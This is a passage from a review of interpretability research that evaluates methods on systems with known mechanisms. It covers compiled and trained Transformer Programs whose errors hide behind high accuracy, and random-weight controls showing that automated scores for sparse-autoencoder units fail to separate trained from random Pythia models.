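The failures are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues think the models that couldn't handle longer inputs have no short program to find, so they call the failure to decompile them a scientific insight rather than a fault of the method. That is plausible, but it makes the method difficult to refute. The method also failed on five formal languages where the model did handle longer inputs, and these cases are more informative. For brackets nested up to three deep, it failed because it couldn't replace the normalisation steps, although it succeeded for depths of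 two, four and twelve. It seems unlikely that only the depth-three model lacks a short program. A known system would be useful here, because if a transformer certainly contains a short program, a failure to decompile it must be the method's fault.

Each of these models does one small task. Huang and colleagues think it is unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, but they think parts of one might be. The program they recovered for copying a string finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. Earlier researchers had found attention heads in real language models that do the same thing.

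### Trained networks that come with their own code

Researchers can also get a known mechanism without designing it themselves, by restricting the network so that training has to produce readable code. Friedman and colleagues introduced networks of this kind, called Transformer Programs, in 2023. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream, each attention head follows an explicit matching rule, and each MLP is a lookup table. Training starts with weighted mixtures of the available choices and gradually narrows each mixture to a single choice, after which the network can be exported as Python code.

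*What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, October 2026) examines programs for nine tasks and shows that much about a program can remain hidden even when every step is visible.

The histogram task is to replace each number in a list with the number of times it occurs, so [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. One learned program got every answer right on its random test set. Given seven copies of 4, however, it output 6 at every position. Its code correctly counts seven 4s, but the program can only output answers that occurred in its training data, and 7 was not among them.

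To see how common such errors were, Lee and colleagues ran a second model of the same design on every list of one to seven numbers drawn from a set of six. It got 42 of the 335,922 lists wrong, or about one in 8,000, and in each of those lists some number occurs six or seven times. A test of 1,000 lists drawn uniformly at random from the whole set would have an 88% chance of missing every error. TracrBench's checks use 1,000 random lists per program, and the 90% matches of Huang and colleagues also rest on random samples, so both could miss errors this rare.

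Based on this diagnosis, Lee and colleagues added training examples with higher counts and trained five new models, all of which got all 335,922 lists right. The diagnosis was useful, but the missing 7 didn't explain every error, since the second model also failed on some lists where the right count was 6.

Other tasks show how a lenient score can hide failure:

| Task | Individual outputs right | Complete answers right |
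|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |
| Addition with hints | 92% | 40% |
| Ranking numbers by frequency | 83% | 16% |
| Addition | 75% | 3% |

In the ranking task, the program should list the distinct numbers from most to least frequent. For [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4] the answer is [4, 3, 1], but it returned [4, 4, 1]. Lee and colleagues traced the error in the second position. Most of the program gave 3 a score of 15.9 and 4 a score of 15.8, enough to narrowly select the correct answer, 3. Another step then correctly counted the 4s, but used the count to subtract 8.6 from the score for 3 and only 1.4 from the score for 4, which put 4 ahead. A retrained program correctly counted the 3s instead and returned [4, 1, 1].

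They could explain individual mistakes in this way but did not recover the full ranking algorithm, even though the code is complete and exact. The 6502 simulation also gave a complete record without an explanation, but a designer's account of the chip existed. For the ranking program, there may be no account simpler than the code. An interpretability method that fails to find a simpler account of a language model might likewise be failing because none exists.

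Making a model readable can also reduce its accuracy. One addition model got 90.5% of complete answers right while it could still blend its choices, but the code exported from it got only 14.2% right. The readable program therefore did not faithfully describe the network it came from, and results on such programs may not carry over even to the unrestricted networks that produced them.

### Random networks as a control

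Some checks of interpretability methods don't require knowing a network's mechanisms. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method meant to find learned features should give clearly worse results on it than on a trained network. Such a network is a limited kind of known system, because all we know is that it has no learned features. Its advantage is that anyone can make one at full scale, with the same architecture as the model under study.

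Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to SAEs. They used the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- the model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
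- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place
- the model as it was before training
- a control that feeds the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word has a consistent representation

They then scored the SAE units automatically. A large language model was given examples of text that activate a unit and wrote a description of it. The model then predicted, using only the description, whether marked words in other examples activate the unit. A description counts as good if these predictions are correct.

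In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. A high score therefore doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found anything the network learned. In many settings, the usual reconstruction measures were also similar for the trained and random versions.

Heap and colleagues don't conclude that the SAEs were wrong about the random networks. Language is itself sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network may largely preserve that structure. If so, a unit that responds to one particular word is a real feature of the activations, even though training didn't produce it. The trained and random models did differ in the range of words their units respond to. In trained models, this range is wider in later layers, as one would expect if the units there represent more abstract ideas, while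 in random models the units in later layers still mostly respond to one or a few words.

Earlier work on one-layer transformers found that automatic scores distinguish trained from random weights. Heap and colleagues found that this gap in scores narrowed as their models grew. Someone who had validated the scores on small networks would therefore have trusted them on large ones, where they no longer distinguish trained from random weights.

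Karvonen and colleagues' tests on chess and Othello networks did separate trained from random weights by a wide margin. This may be because the tests compared units with the known state of the board, and a unit that responds to a single move is easy to describe but carries little information about the board. Another possible reason, given by Heap and colleagues, is that board games lack the sparse structure of language, so a random network has less of it to pass on. Either way, random controls can show that a score measures the wrong thing, but a method that passes may still give a false account of what the trained network does.

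### A minimum test or a poor guide

Many people who build these testbeds consider them a minimum test, and several failures support this view. ACDC missed one of two interchangeable inputs in a hand-built network, and trained networks may well have such backups. The joystick's gradient was zero, as gradients can also be in networks whose neurons switch off. In both cases, researchers could find the failure and its cause because they knew the correct answer, and they would probably have found neither in a language model.

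A system that is simple for a person to understand may still be hard for an interpretability method. An SAE has nothing to separate in a compiled transformer, and exact patching failed on a planted circuit but did very well on GPT-2. A low score on a known system therefore isn't enough to reject a method. The case for using such a system as a minimum test is much stronger when someone has traced the failure to a cause and checked that trained networks share it.

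The opposite worry is that researchers will tune their methods to the testbeds. Suppose they adjust methods until 99% of those that work on trained networks pass, along with 97% of those that don't. In the earlier illustration, a pass would then leave confidence that a method works on trained networks at 30%. This can happen without anyone cheating. Tan and colleagues compared 46 configurations of their graph neural network and chose one by its performance on planted circuits. They tested it properly, on planted circuits it hadn't seen, but choosing this way still favours configurations that work on planted circuits.

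Researchers can tune a method to a faithfulness score on GPT-2 just as they can to a known system, and *MIB* keeps a private test set with unfamiliar names and objects partly for this reason. Known systems have an advantage because researchers can write new programs and compile or plant them after a method is finished, whereas nobody can produce a new language model with a known circuit on request.

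However, new programs from the same compiler will have the same quirks, so a method tuned to Tracr's clean zeros would pass on all of them. It is harder to tune a method to several different kinds of testbed. For example, Matryoshka SAEs ranked very differently on the two artificial datasets, and a developer who had used only one would not have known that the ranking depended on the dataset.
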